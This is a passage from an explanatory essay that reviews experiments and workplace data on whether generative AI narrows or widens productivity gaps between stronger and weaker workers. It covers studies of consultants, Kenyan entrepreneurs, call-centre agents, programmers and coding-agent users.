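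A worker might also have good reason to keep doing a task that a machine does better. In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell considers jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. For example, a lawyer who reads every contract in a deal may give better advice about it than one who reads only summaries. In such jobs, a machine that can do only a few of the related tasks has little effect, because people keep doing those tasks to do the others better. Once a machine can do the remaining tasks too, the effect is larger, because it then makes sense to hand over the whole set. An early trial could therefore find almost no change in the gap even though a slightly better machine would change it considerably.

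### Jobs that change

Employers can also reorganise work around a machine, and a model with fixed jobs can't capture the effect. Of the two workers with opposite strengths, one has a skill of 4 in drafting and 1 in checking, and the other has 1 in drafting and 2 in checking. Working separately, they produce 3.41 in total. If the first only drafted and the second only checked, they would produce 5.66 together, assuming that an extra hour on a task is as productive as the first. They would then have no separate outputs, so there would be no performance gap to measure, and their pay would depend on how easily the employer could replace each of them. The workers with skills of 4 and 8, and 1 and 2, would gain nothing from dividing the work this way, because the stronger one is four times as good at both tasks.

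Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks left over after automation stay in the same job, because some are awkward to separate. For example, professionals usually file their own expenses claims because only the traveller knows why a business trip cost what it did. Autor and Thompson's argument depends on this assumption, because if an employer could hand an accounting clerk's leftover simple tasks to a lower-paid worker, the clerk's work would become more expert without automation. Nineteenth-century factory owners split up shoemaking in much this way.

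In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) let the mix of tasks within each job change. Workers in their model have different combinations of skills and choose the occupations that suit them. When AI automates one task, the others become a larger part of the job, and a worker who is good at those gains relative to a colleague hired for the automated one. They find that these shifts have large effects on earnings, which vary a good deal from person to person, so a worker can lose pay because of AI without losing the job.

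## Controlled experiments with AI assistants

Researchers can test predictions like these by randomly choosing who gets an AI assistant. Benzell and Myers list ten studies, eight of them randomised, that compared how much stronger and weaker workers gained from a new tool. The gap narrowed in seven, in work ranging from copywriting to taxi driving, and widened in three.

Most participants in these studies already did the same kind of work, and hiring selects people who are more alike than the general public. A trial inside one firm can show whether a weaker consultant catches up with a stronger one, but not whether someone who left education at 18 catches up with a graduate.

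### A business problem in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 completed between September and November 2025. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of a further course, and most had finished it.

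Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances shop. An attached report contained all the necessary information in text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with the cause of the problem and a proposed solution. About half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. The researchers told the others not to seek outside help but estimate that 13 per cent of them used AI anyway, which would make the assistant look slightly less useful than it was.

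Another OpenAI model marked each reply ten times against a detailed rubric, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. An AI marker might favour text that sounds like its own, so two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies, without knowing who had used the assistant. Their marks correlated with the model's at more than 0.9.

In the table, zero is the average score of less educated people without AI, and one unit is the standard deviation of their scores.

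| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| Main task, more educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap on the main task | 0.548 | 0.139 | – |
| Follow-up without AI, less educated | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Follow-up without AI, more educated | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.071 |
| Gap on the follow-up | 0.300 | 0.200 | – |

The assistant helped both groups, but it helped the less educated more and closed about three-quarters of the gap. With AI, the less educated did considerably better than the more educated did without it. The data are consistent with a remaining gap of anywhere from zero to about 0.3. The assistant saved the less educated about one minute and the more educated about a minute and a half, so there was no sign of levelling in speed.

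A smaller gap between two groups does not necessarily make individuals more alike. The published standard errors imply that the spread of scores among less educated people was about the same with AI (1.02) as without it (1.00). Among the more educated it fell a little, from about 1.12 to 1.05. Across both groups it fell only from about 1.10 to 1.04, because schooling accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation without AI. The assistant removed most of the advantage associated with schooling but left most of the inequality between individuals, though some of that inequality must come from luck and effort.

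According to *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025), recent evidence suggests that computers increased inequality by education but reduced it by cognitive ability. An experiment that sorts people only by education therefore can't show how AI affects the gap between people with the same education but different cognitive ability.

### How people used the assistant

The chat logs help explain why a small gap may have remained. Among the 471 people who used the assistant, both education groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task. Around two-thirds asked it to draft the reply, and 64 per cent pasted a complete piece of its text into their answer.

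More educated participants used the assistant somewhat more skilfully. They gave it more detailed guidance on how to think through the problem, and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to work through the conversation in an organised way. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's text whole, while more educated participants more often combined it with their own. The more educated participants' habits were associated with higher scores, but Cruces and colleagues treat the link as a correlation. People who write good instructions for an assistant may also be better at spotting what is wrong with a report.

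Scores varied much more with how heavily participants relied on the assistant than with their education. Participants who asked for help with more of the task than the median participant scored about 1.9 on average, however long they spent on it. Those who asked for less help scored about 0.9 if they spent longer than the median time and about 0.55 if they did not. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so some of this difference may reflect motivation.

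### What remained when the assistant was gone

Immediately after sending their reply, participants had to summarise the root cause of the problem for their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material, all without the assistant. Less educated participants who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not. The gain for more educated participants was smaller and could be due to chance.

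This is reassuring, because people who had handed the work to the assistant might have been unable to explain it. But it is weak evidence that AI narrowed the ability gap. The gap was 0.30 among people who had never had the assistant and 0.20 among those who had, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The questions also covered a problem that participants had just worked on, so anyone who had read a correct answer a few minutes earlier had an advantage. Scores improved only on the open question about the root cause, not on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues therefore describe the gain as carrying over rather than as learning.

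Time spent on the task mattered more in the follow-up than in the main task. Heavy users of the assistant who spent longer than the median time scored 0.73 on the follow-up, compared with 0.07 for quicker heavy users, although the two groups' replies to the boss had been equally good. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for education, age, sex and work experience, but none of these measures how conscientious a person is.

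Cruces and colleagues do not present their results as a forecast of pay, which also depends on whom firms hire, as Lichtinger warned. Their participants had equal access to the assistant and a short tutorial, and the problem required no trade-specific knowledge. María Lombardi, one of the researchers, argues in Arab News' *Will AI level up skills — or widen inequality?* that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on the companies and institutions that shape its use. More educated people already use AI more, which could offset the levelling effect.

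### Earlier experiments with writers and consultants

The Argentine result fits a pattern that first appeared in 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks, such as press releases and emails, and let some of them use ChatGPT. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, access to ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who had written worse on an earlier exercise gained more. A study of customer-support agents found a similar pattern among new and less skilled staff.

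Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026; results first released in 2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm that accepts about 1 per cent of applicants. Every consultant first did an exercise without AI. The researchers then gave a third no AI, a third GPT-4, and a third GPT-4 with some training in how to use it.

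Just over half of the consultants, 385, worked on 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe. They had to propose ideas, divide the market into segments, draft a press release and write a memo to inspire staff. Those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster. Human graders rated their work about 30 per cent higher with GPT-4 alone and 34 per cent higher with both GPT-4 and the training.

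The best-known result is that AI helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones. In the 2023 version of the study, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first exercise improved by 43 per cent with AI, and those in the top half by 17 per cent. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the figures from the published version as 31 and 11 per cent.

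These percentages describe averages within each half, not the full spread of scores. The standard deviation of the consultants' quality scores was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. These are about 10, 11 and 9 per cent of the respective average scores. So the consultants' work improved a great deal but did not become clearly more equal. One possible reason is that AI changed which consultants did best. A reader of Noah Smith's essay expected this to happen when a job comes to depend on a new skill.

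### A task beyond GPT-4

The other 373 consultants advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers chose the problem because people could solve it but GPT-4, given only the instructions and the files, would get it wrong.

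Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received training. The consultants were free to reject GPT-4's advice, but many followed it. The training may even have made them trust it more, although the difference between the two AI groups is only borderline significant.

AI also made the consultants' reasoning look better. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 5.9 without AI, and 6.9 and 7.3 in the two groups that used it. Scores rose for both right and wrong recommendations. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have rated the less accurate groups more highly.

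The result shows that a capable professional can do worse with an assistant than without one, a possibility that the model by Benzell and Myers leaves out. It does not show whether weaker consultants lost more than stronger ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite an experiment with law school exams in which the weakest students made very large gains and the strongest did worse. The gap narrows when a strong student accepts a mediocre answer, but that is not an improvement.

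### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business assistant based on GPT-4 and compared revenues and profits over five months. This is a much harder test than a writing exercise because the owners had to decide what their business needed and then do it.

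The assistant had no clear effect on the average business. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by just over 15 per cent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 per cent for weaker owners and makes a more cautious claim about the gain for stronger ones.

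If one owner earned 100 a month and another 200, a loss of 8 per cent for the first and a gain of 15 per cent for the second would leave them with 92 and 230. The gap between them would grow from 100 to 138, and the ratio of their earnings from 2 to 2.5.

Otis and colleagues found that weak and strong owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. An assistant might suggest cutting prices, advertising or adding a new product, any of which could suit one shop but not another. An owner with a good sense of the business would be more likely to ignore the wrong suggestion.

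### A debating contest in Spain

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes a debating contest among 142 undergraduates in spring 2023. Students debated one-on-one on questions such as whether the state should set rents. After a first round without AI, half of them received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. Experienced debaters and debating teachers scored recordings of the debates out of 50 without knowing who had used AI.

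Scores were about 2 per cent higher with ChatGPT overall, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with a merit scholarship scored 11.8 per cent higher with it, while the others gained 1.5 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Students in the top half of the first round also benefited, but those in the bottom half did not. The paper reports the top half's gain as 5.2 per cent in one place and as 2.36 points, or about 8 per cent, in another.

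Scholarship holders improved on four of the judges' five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and their ability to rebut an opponent. The other students improved only on the clarity of their position. Roldán-Monés suggests that ChatGPT could organise anybody's speech, but that telling its good evidence from its bad took ability. ChatGPT was also prone to inventing references at the time.

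This is the weakest of the experiments in which stronger people gained more, because the sample is small. About 15 per cent of the students held a scholarship, roughly 9 with ChatGPT and 12 without, so a few good speakers could account for much of the result. Without ChatGPT, scholarship holders scored no better than other students (30.2 points against 30.5). If scholarships measure ability, AI would have created a gap between stronger and weaker students rather than widened an existing one. That is a more surprising result, and it needs a larger study to confirm it.

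### Forecasting company earnings

Alex Kim and four colleagues studied investors in *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024). According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, they ran two surveys using transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. The transcripts covered 200 firms from 2010 to 2022. Some participants worked from the original transcript and others from a GPT-4o summary suited to their level of expertise.

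Compared with the transcripts, the summaries made sophisticated investors' forecasts of the next year's earnings 18 per cent more accurate and unsophisticated investors' forecasts 7 per cent more accurate. Both groups benefited, unlike in Kenya, but the people who already knew more about finance increased their lead. The experiment did not include trading costs, so it does not show who would make more money.

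### Using an answer and using advice

One explanation for the split is that AI narrows skill gaps on fixed, well-defined tasks but favours stronger people when they have to choose what to ask and which advice to follow. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four experiments with more complex tasks. AI generally improved the work in all four, but its effect on inequality was mixed, and gaps were more likely to persist or grow when the task was ambiguous or needed judgement.

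| Experiment | What the AI supplied | What people still had to do | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine business problem | A draft reply | Check and edit it | Narrowed |
| Consultants' shoe tasks | Ideas and draft documents | Select and edit them | Weaker half gained more, but overall spread did not clearly narrow |
| Kenyan businesses | Business advice | Choose which advice to follow and carry it out | Widened |
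| Debating | Arguments and examples | Judge them, deliver them and answer an opponent | Widened |
| Earnings forecasts | A summary | Work out what it meant for profits | Widened |

The explanation needs two changes. Choosing what to ask doesn't seem to explain the differences between people. Strong and weak Kenyan owners asked similar questions, and the investors didn't need to ask anything. In Argentina, people chose what to ask and the more educated asked slightly better questions, but the gap still shrank. Whether the task is well defined doesn't matter much either. Inventing a shoe for a neglected market is a very open-ended task, and the weaker consultants still gained more.

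It does seem to matter whether people can hand in the AI's output as finished work. Most of the Argentine participants pasted the assistant's text straight into their reply, and that was enough for a good mark. A shopkeeper who gets advice from an AI still has to carry it out. The debating result fits this pattern, because the one thing that helped weaker students was structure, which they could copy into a speech. The taxi app in Yokohama and broadband in Norway differed in the same way, since the app gave drivers a route while broadband gave professionals more information to interpret.

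The consultants' brand problem shows that people who hand in an AI's answer do only as well as the AI. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this by asking people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. People followed the chatbot just as readily when the researchers said it belonged to a bank with an interest in the sale. The experiment did not compare stronger and weaker investors, but it suggests that many people have trouble rejecting bad advice even when the choice is simple.

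Skill at using AI might also create gaps between people. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of learning with AI, found that gaps associated with grades and prior knowledge narrowed, while a new gap opened between people who worked well with the AI and people who did not. This resembles the Argentine results, where heavy and light users of the assistant differed far more than the two education groups did. It is less clear whether the new gap would last or whether most people would learn to work well with AI in a few weeks.

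None of this properly tests the explanation, because the experiments also differ in country, AI model, length and measure of success. A better test would keep the people and the problem the same and change only the form of the help. For example, half of a group of shopkeepers could receive ten suggestions and the other half a single step-by-step plan. If the explanation is right, the weaker shopkeepers should do better with the plan, provided the plan is good.

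### Ceilings

If a test is so easy with AI that most people get full marks, the strongest people have no room to improve and the gap closes automatically. In Argentina, about 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated reached the top band of scores with AI, so the limit may have held back more of the stronger group. The limit is unlikely to explain most of the result, because nearly four-fifths of that group still had room to improve. As a check, an independent researcher had an AI compare replies in pairs and rank them the way chess players are ranked, which has no maximum score, and the gap still narrowed. The consultants' shoe tasks left more room to improve, with average scores below 6 out of 10 even with AI.

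Part of the Argentine result depends on how the gap is measured. Without AI, 49.5 per cent of the less educated and 64.7 per cent of the more educated found the root cause of the business problem. With AI, the figures were 84.1 and 88.1 per cent, so the gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 4. Both groups missed the cause less often with AI, but the less educated were still about 1.34 times as likely as the more educated to miss it, only slightly down from 1.43 times without AI.

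### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can make people of equal skill seem to gain unequally, because an unlucky first score tends to be followed by a higher one. Suppose that two equally good consultants score 4 and 6 on the first exercise and both score 6 on the second. The first consultant's score has risen by 50 per cent and the second's has not changed.

The objection is serious for the consultants' figures of 43 and 17 per cent, because they compare people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores, not to the scores of similar people without AI. The first exercise was also probably a poor guide to skill. Across all three groups, a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks. Some of this weak link could be due to AI levelling people out, but some must be due to luck, and the percentages do not separate the two. The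 average gain from AI avoids this problem because it comes from a comparison with the control group.

The Argentine experiment avoids this problem because education doesn't change with a person's luck on the day. Regression to the mean also can't explain why stronger people gained more in Kenya or Spain. It would make weaker people appear to improve, which if anything makes those results more surprising.

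### Low stakes

One objection to Smith's essay was that such experiments have low stakes. The prizes in Argentina were modest but not trivial. The best performers received a gift card worth 25,000 pesos, about 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for roughly 20 minutes' work. Dell'Acqua's consultants had more at stake. The bottom 5 per cent did not receive recognition that counted towards their bonus, and the firm told the supervisors of the top 20 per cent how well they had done.

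The stakes were highest in Kenya, where the owners' own income was at risk, and the gap widened there, which gives the sceptics some support. But stakes alone don't explain the results, since the stronger Spanish students also gained more when competing for €100 vouchers. Real businesses also differ from exercises in that they face customers and competitors, and their owners have months to use the advice or stop listening to it.

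Short experiments also give people little time to learn the tool. Most of the Argentines had used AI before, but fewer than half of the Spanish students had ever tried ChatGPT. A gap between people on their first day with a system may shrink or grow as they get used to it. The longest of these tests, in Kenya, lasted five months.

### Old models

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and much stronger systems are now available. The result on the consultants' brand problem is probably the most dated. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can make AI capable of any such task, and a system that read the interview notes correctly would improve its users' performance instead of harming it. Better advice should also help the weaker Kenyan owners by giving them fewer bad suggestions to choose from, though they would still have to carry out the good ones.

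Cruces and colleagues say that the levelling found in Argentina could weaken or reverse as models improve, because it reflects an assistant that was good at what the less educated found hardest, such as organising information and writing fluently. Benzell and Myers give the same warning, based on their model. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a current system, but the problem might have to be harder, because if nearly everybody got full marks, the results could not show who was better.

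None of these experiments gave people an AI agent, a system that carries out a long piece of work largely by itself. An agent could have read the Argentine boss's email, found the cause and sent the reply without the participant's help. In longer projects, people would still have to decide what the agent should do and whether to accept the result. The consultants' brand problem and the Kenyan trial come closest to testing those skills. In the first, professionals accepted wrong answers they could have caught, and in the second, the weaker owners ended up worse off.

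## Records of AI in use at work

The experiments gave people a set exercise, and apart from the Kenyan trial, most were over within hours. Records from employers and software companies cover longer periods and people's actual jobs. But these workers often decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who choose to may already differ from those who don't.

### A call centre and its best agents

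*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) largely avoids this problem. The company it studied introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare customer-support agents who had it with those still waiting. The data covered 5,172 agents, who helped business customers with technical problems.

The assistant raised the number of problems that agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30 per cent more per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that an agent with two months' experience who used the assistant performed about as well as an unassisted agent with more than six months' experience.

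Suppose a new agent resolves 2 problems an hour and one of the best agents resolves 3. A gain of 30 per cent raises the new agent's rate to 2.6. If the best agent gains nothing, the absolute gap falls from 1 problem an hour to 0.4, and the ratio of the best agent's rate to the new agent's falls from 1.5 to about 1.15.

The assistant could do this because its developers had trained it on millions of past conversations, including those of the company's top performers. When a customer described a problem, the assistant suggested questions to ask and ways to explain the answer, which the agent could use or ignore. New agents therefore saw the kind of reply a top performer might have given, while top performers saw suggestions close to what they would have written anyway.

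The 2023 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues described the evidence for this explanation as suggestive. Newer agents moved more quickly along the usual learning curve, as they would if the assistant were passing on what their colleagues knew. The researchers also found that agents, particularly those outside the United States, wrote more fluent English, and that more agents stayed in the job.

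The result for new agents is probably more reliable than the result for less skilled ones, because regression to the mean can distort a ranking by past performance but not a ranking by time in the job. However, time in the job is only a weak proxy for cognitive ability.

The loss of quality among the best agents may not be limited to this company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operations, reports that AI may disrupt the workflows of top-performing agents. An agent who already knows the answer might lose concentration while reading a suggestion, or accept one that is worse than their own answer.

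The company in the call-centre study also introduced its assistant before ChatGPT existed. An assistant that learns from a firm's best agents is naturally limited to their level, so it helps weaker agents more almost by design. Companies now use more capable systems in a different way. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in March that automated support for billing and payment questions was a common use among its business customers. Where software deals with customers by itself, the remaining agents presumably get the harder cases, and a colleague's old answers may be less help with those.

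### Programmers on GitHub

Programmers use AI for a much larger share of their work than most people do, and many publish their code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Because GitHub records every change, researchers can look for signs of AI use in the code itself without relying on what programmers report.

For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) first built a detector for AI-written code. They took Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from 2018, before capable AI models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They trained the detector on the resulting pairs of functions, which did the same job but were written by a person and by an AI. Given one function of each kind, it would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96 per cent of the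 time.

The researchers then compared each programmer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. They measured output in commits, the batches of changes a programmer saves to a project. Comparing programmers with themselves removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent between those who like AI and those who don't.

The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers more than 30 million contributions by roughly 160,000 developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent. AI had raised average output by about 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, but all the measurable gain went to experienced programmers.

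The earlier version had already established that beginners used AI more, and Daniotti and colleagues remarked that, other things equal, this would narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior programmers. Other things weren't equal, so anyone relying on a survey that recorded only how often people used AI would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The reason beginners gained so little is less clear. A call-centre agent can send a suggested reply straight to the customer, but a programmer has to fit new code into an existing program and debug it, and experienced programmers are better at that. The call-centre assistant had also learned that company's best answers, while a general coding tool in 2024 had little information about the particular project. The two studies also cover different ranges of experience, since a support agent can become proficient in months and a programmer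 may take years.

Commits are also a crude measure, because they count changes regardless of quality. A beginner might use AI to write something they could not have written alone, without making more commits. In the earlier version, Daniotti and colleagues found that programmers who used more AI tried more unfamiliar software libraries, which are ready-made components for programs. The data cover only public Python projects, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not design the study to establish cause and effect. For instance, programmers might turn to AI in busy periods, when they would have produced more anyway. But that objection applies to beginners too, and their output did not rise.

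### A withdrawn study of scientists

For about six months, the most striking evidence that AI widens skill gaps came from a study of materials scientists. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about an AI tool that proposed new materials. He wrote that a large American company had given the tool to more than 1,000 scientists in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. By his account, the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

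In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT's review was confidential, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the paper are sound.

None of the paper's figures should count as evidence that AI widens skill gaps, because there is doubt about whether the data describe real events. Readers can't allow for that as they could for a small sample or poor measurements. The paper's loss of credibility is not evidence that AI narrows them, either.

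Losing the paper matters because it seemed to confirm the plausible idea that AI rewards people who can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The remaining evidence includes the Kenyan trial, in which the stronger owners gained about 15 per cent, and the GitHub records, which show an average gain of under 4 per cent. The case that AI widens skill gaps is therefore less dramatic than it looked in early 2025.

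### Directing a coding agent

The GitHub data end in 2024, when most programmers used AI to suggest code that they then added to their projects themselves. Coding agents have since taken over much of that step. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, takes instructions in ordinary language, then reads a project's files, writes code, runs it and tries to correct its own errors.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. The agent typically took about ten actions per instruction.

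Anthropic used a Claude model to read each transcript and rate the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measures expertise in the problem at hand, not in programming generally. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice a case the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

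A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as code that passed its tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The next table compares users' results, with success rates adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
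|---|---|---|
| Verified success, per cent of sessions | 15 | 28–33 |
| At least partial success, per cent of sessions | 77 | 91–92 |
| At least partial success after running into trouble, per cent | 60 | 80–81 |
| Failed with no code written after running into trouble, per cent | 19 | 5–7 |

Most of the difference is between novices and everyone else. People with a working grasp of the problem did almost as well as people with deep knowledge of it. Experts also got more from each instruction, which typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice.

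A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other occupations 29 per cent. Their rates of at least partial success were nearly identical, at 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better. The five-point gap in verified success did not change over the seven months, although both groups improved.

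The agent thus works much like the forklift. It writes the code, so being able to code gives a smaller advantage. Someone still has to direct it, and people who understand the problem do this better. An accountant and a programmer who both want a bookkeeping script may now get one about equally easily, but the accountant is more likely to know what the script should do.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so an error in one rating could carry over into the other. For example, the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects the user. If a session goes badly for reasons unrelated to expertise, the user may seem confused and receive a lower rating. Success would then raise measured expertise, in addition to expertise raising success. A fairer test would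 rate each user's expertise before the session began, or from the opening instruction alone.

Anthropic checked the model's descriptions against automatic records, which showed that code had changed in more than 90 per cent of the sessions the model described as writing or changing code. The model's ratings also agreed with those of a stronger model in most cases, but the stronger model could make the same mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anybody used the code afterwards. Its two main conclusions, that expertise still helps and that people can manage without programming skills, both suit a company that sells Claude Code.

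The comparison between occupations has a different problem, because a lawyer who chooses to work with a coding agent is hardly a typical lawyer and may well have picked up some programming already. Lawyers may also ask for simple scripts while software engineers repair large systems, in which case similar success rates would not mean similar skill. Anthropic inferred people's occupations from clues in about 70 per cent of sessions, without asking them.

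Domain expertise is not the same as cognitive ability either, since a very bright newcomer to accounting would count as a novice. But clever people tend to learn a field faster, so a tool that rewards domain knowledge may still favour them in the long run. The modest gap between intermediate and expert users suggests that this advantage is limited, because many people can reach a working grasp of their own field.

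### Practice with the tool

Using AI may be a skill in itself. Agrawal and colleagues built one of their models around that possibility, and in Argentina people who relied heavily on the assistant scored much higher than those who didn't. They used it for only a few minutes, so we can't tell whether such a gap would last.

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its models, used data from a week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users had a success rate about 10 per cent higher, or roughly 5 percentage points. A Claude model judged success here too.

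Longer-standing users might bring easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as a financial valuation of a particular company. The difference between longer-standing and newer users fell to about 3 points, and was about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Longer-standing users were also more likely to use Claude for work and to go back and forth with it over a draft, and less likely to hand over a task outright.

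Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use AI well by using it. It also acknowledges that the pattern could arise without any learning, because early users were unusual and those who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could raise the average success rate. Suppose that 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 40 per cent of their conversations and half in 60 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent. If 30 people from the weaker half leave within six months, the average among those who remain rises to about 54 per cent, even though nobody has improved.

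That is as large as the difference Anthropic found after all its adjustments. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit, to separate the two explanations. If learning explains most of the difference, early users' advantage should shrink as latecomers gain practice, unless the systems change so fast that old habits stop being useful or early users keep learning just as quickly.

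### Who uses AI at work

Records from AI companies cover only the people who use their products, and are a poor guide to those people's occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in one such dataset fell under a task called editing written materials, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations whose official description includes that task. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a legal document, and the conversation usually doesn't reveal the user's job.

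In four rounds of a nationally representative American survey between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. AI use was highest in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work.

Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI. Use differed a good deal among people doing very similar jobs, so the type of work explains only part of the pattern. Clerical workers used AI less than expected from their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may lack technical skills or face privacy rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy tended to use AI more than expected.

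The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation that helped fund the work, published the paper in September 2026. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Monroe (2026) explains the paper for general readers.

The campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans in the workforce in June 2026. Groundwork's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers. Four-fifths of college graduates used it at least occasionally, while half of the workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never did. Groundwork campaigns against economic inequality, but other pollsters have found similar results.

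Gallup surveyed more than 17,000 workers for *The American Job Quality Study* (2026). Of those who used AI at least weekly, 52 per cent held a "quality job", compared with 32 per cent of those who never used it. A quality job offers fair pay, safety, a stable schedule, a say in decisions and room to advance. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) describes AI users as already more likely to hold such jobs, so the gap does not show that AI improved their work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in the same study, 28 per cent of employees used AI at least weekly and 54 per cent had not used it at work.

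The largest of these surveys also asked how much time AI saved. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) drew on answers from 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. They counted workers as saving time if they used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week.

| Per cent of all workers | Use AI at least monthly | Save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|---|
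| High school graduates | 30 | 20 |
| Workers with a graduate degree | 74 | 59 |

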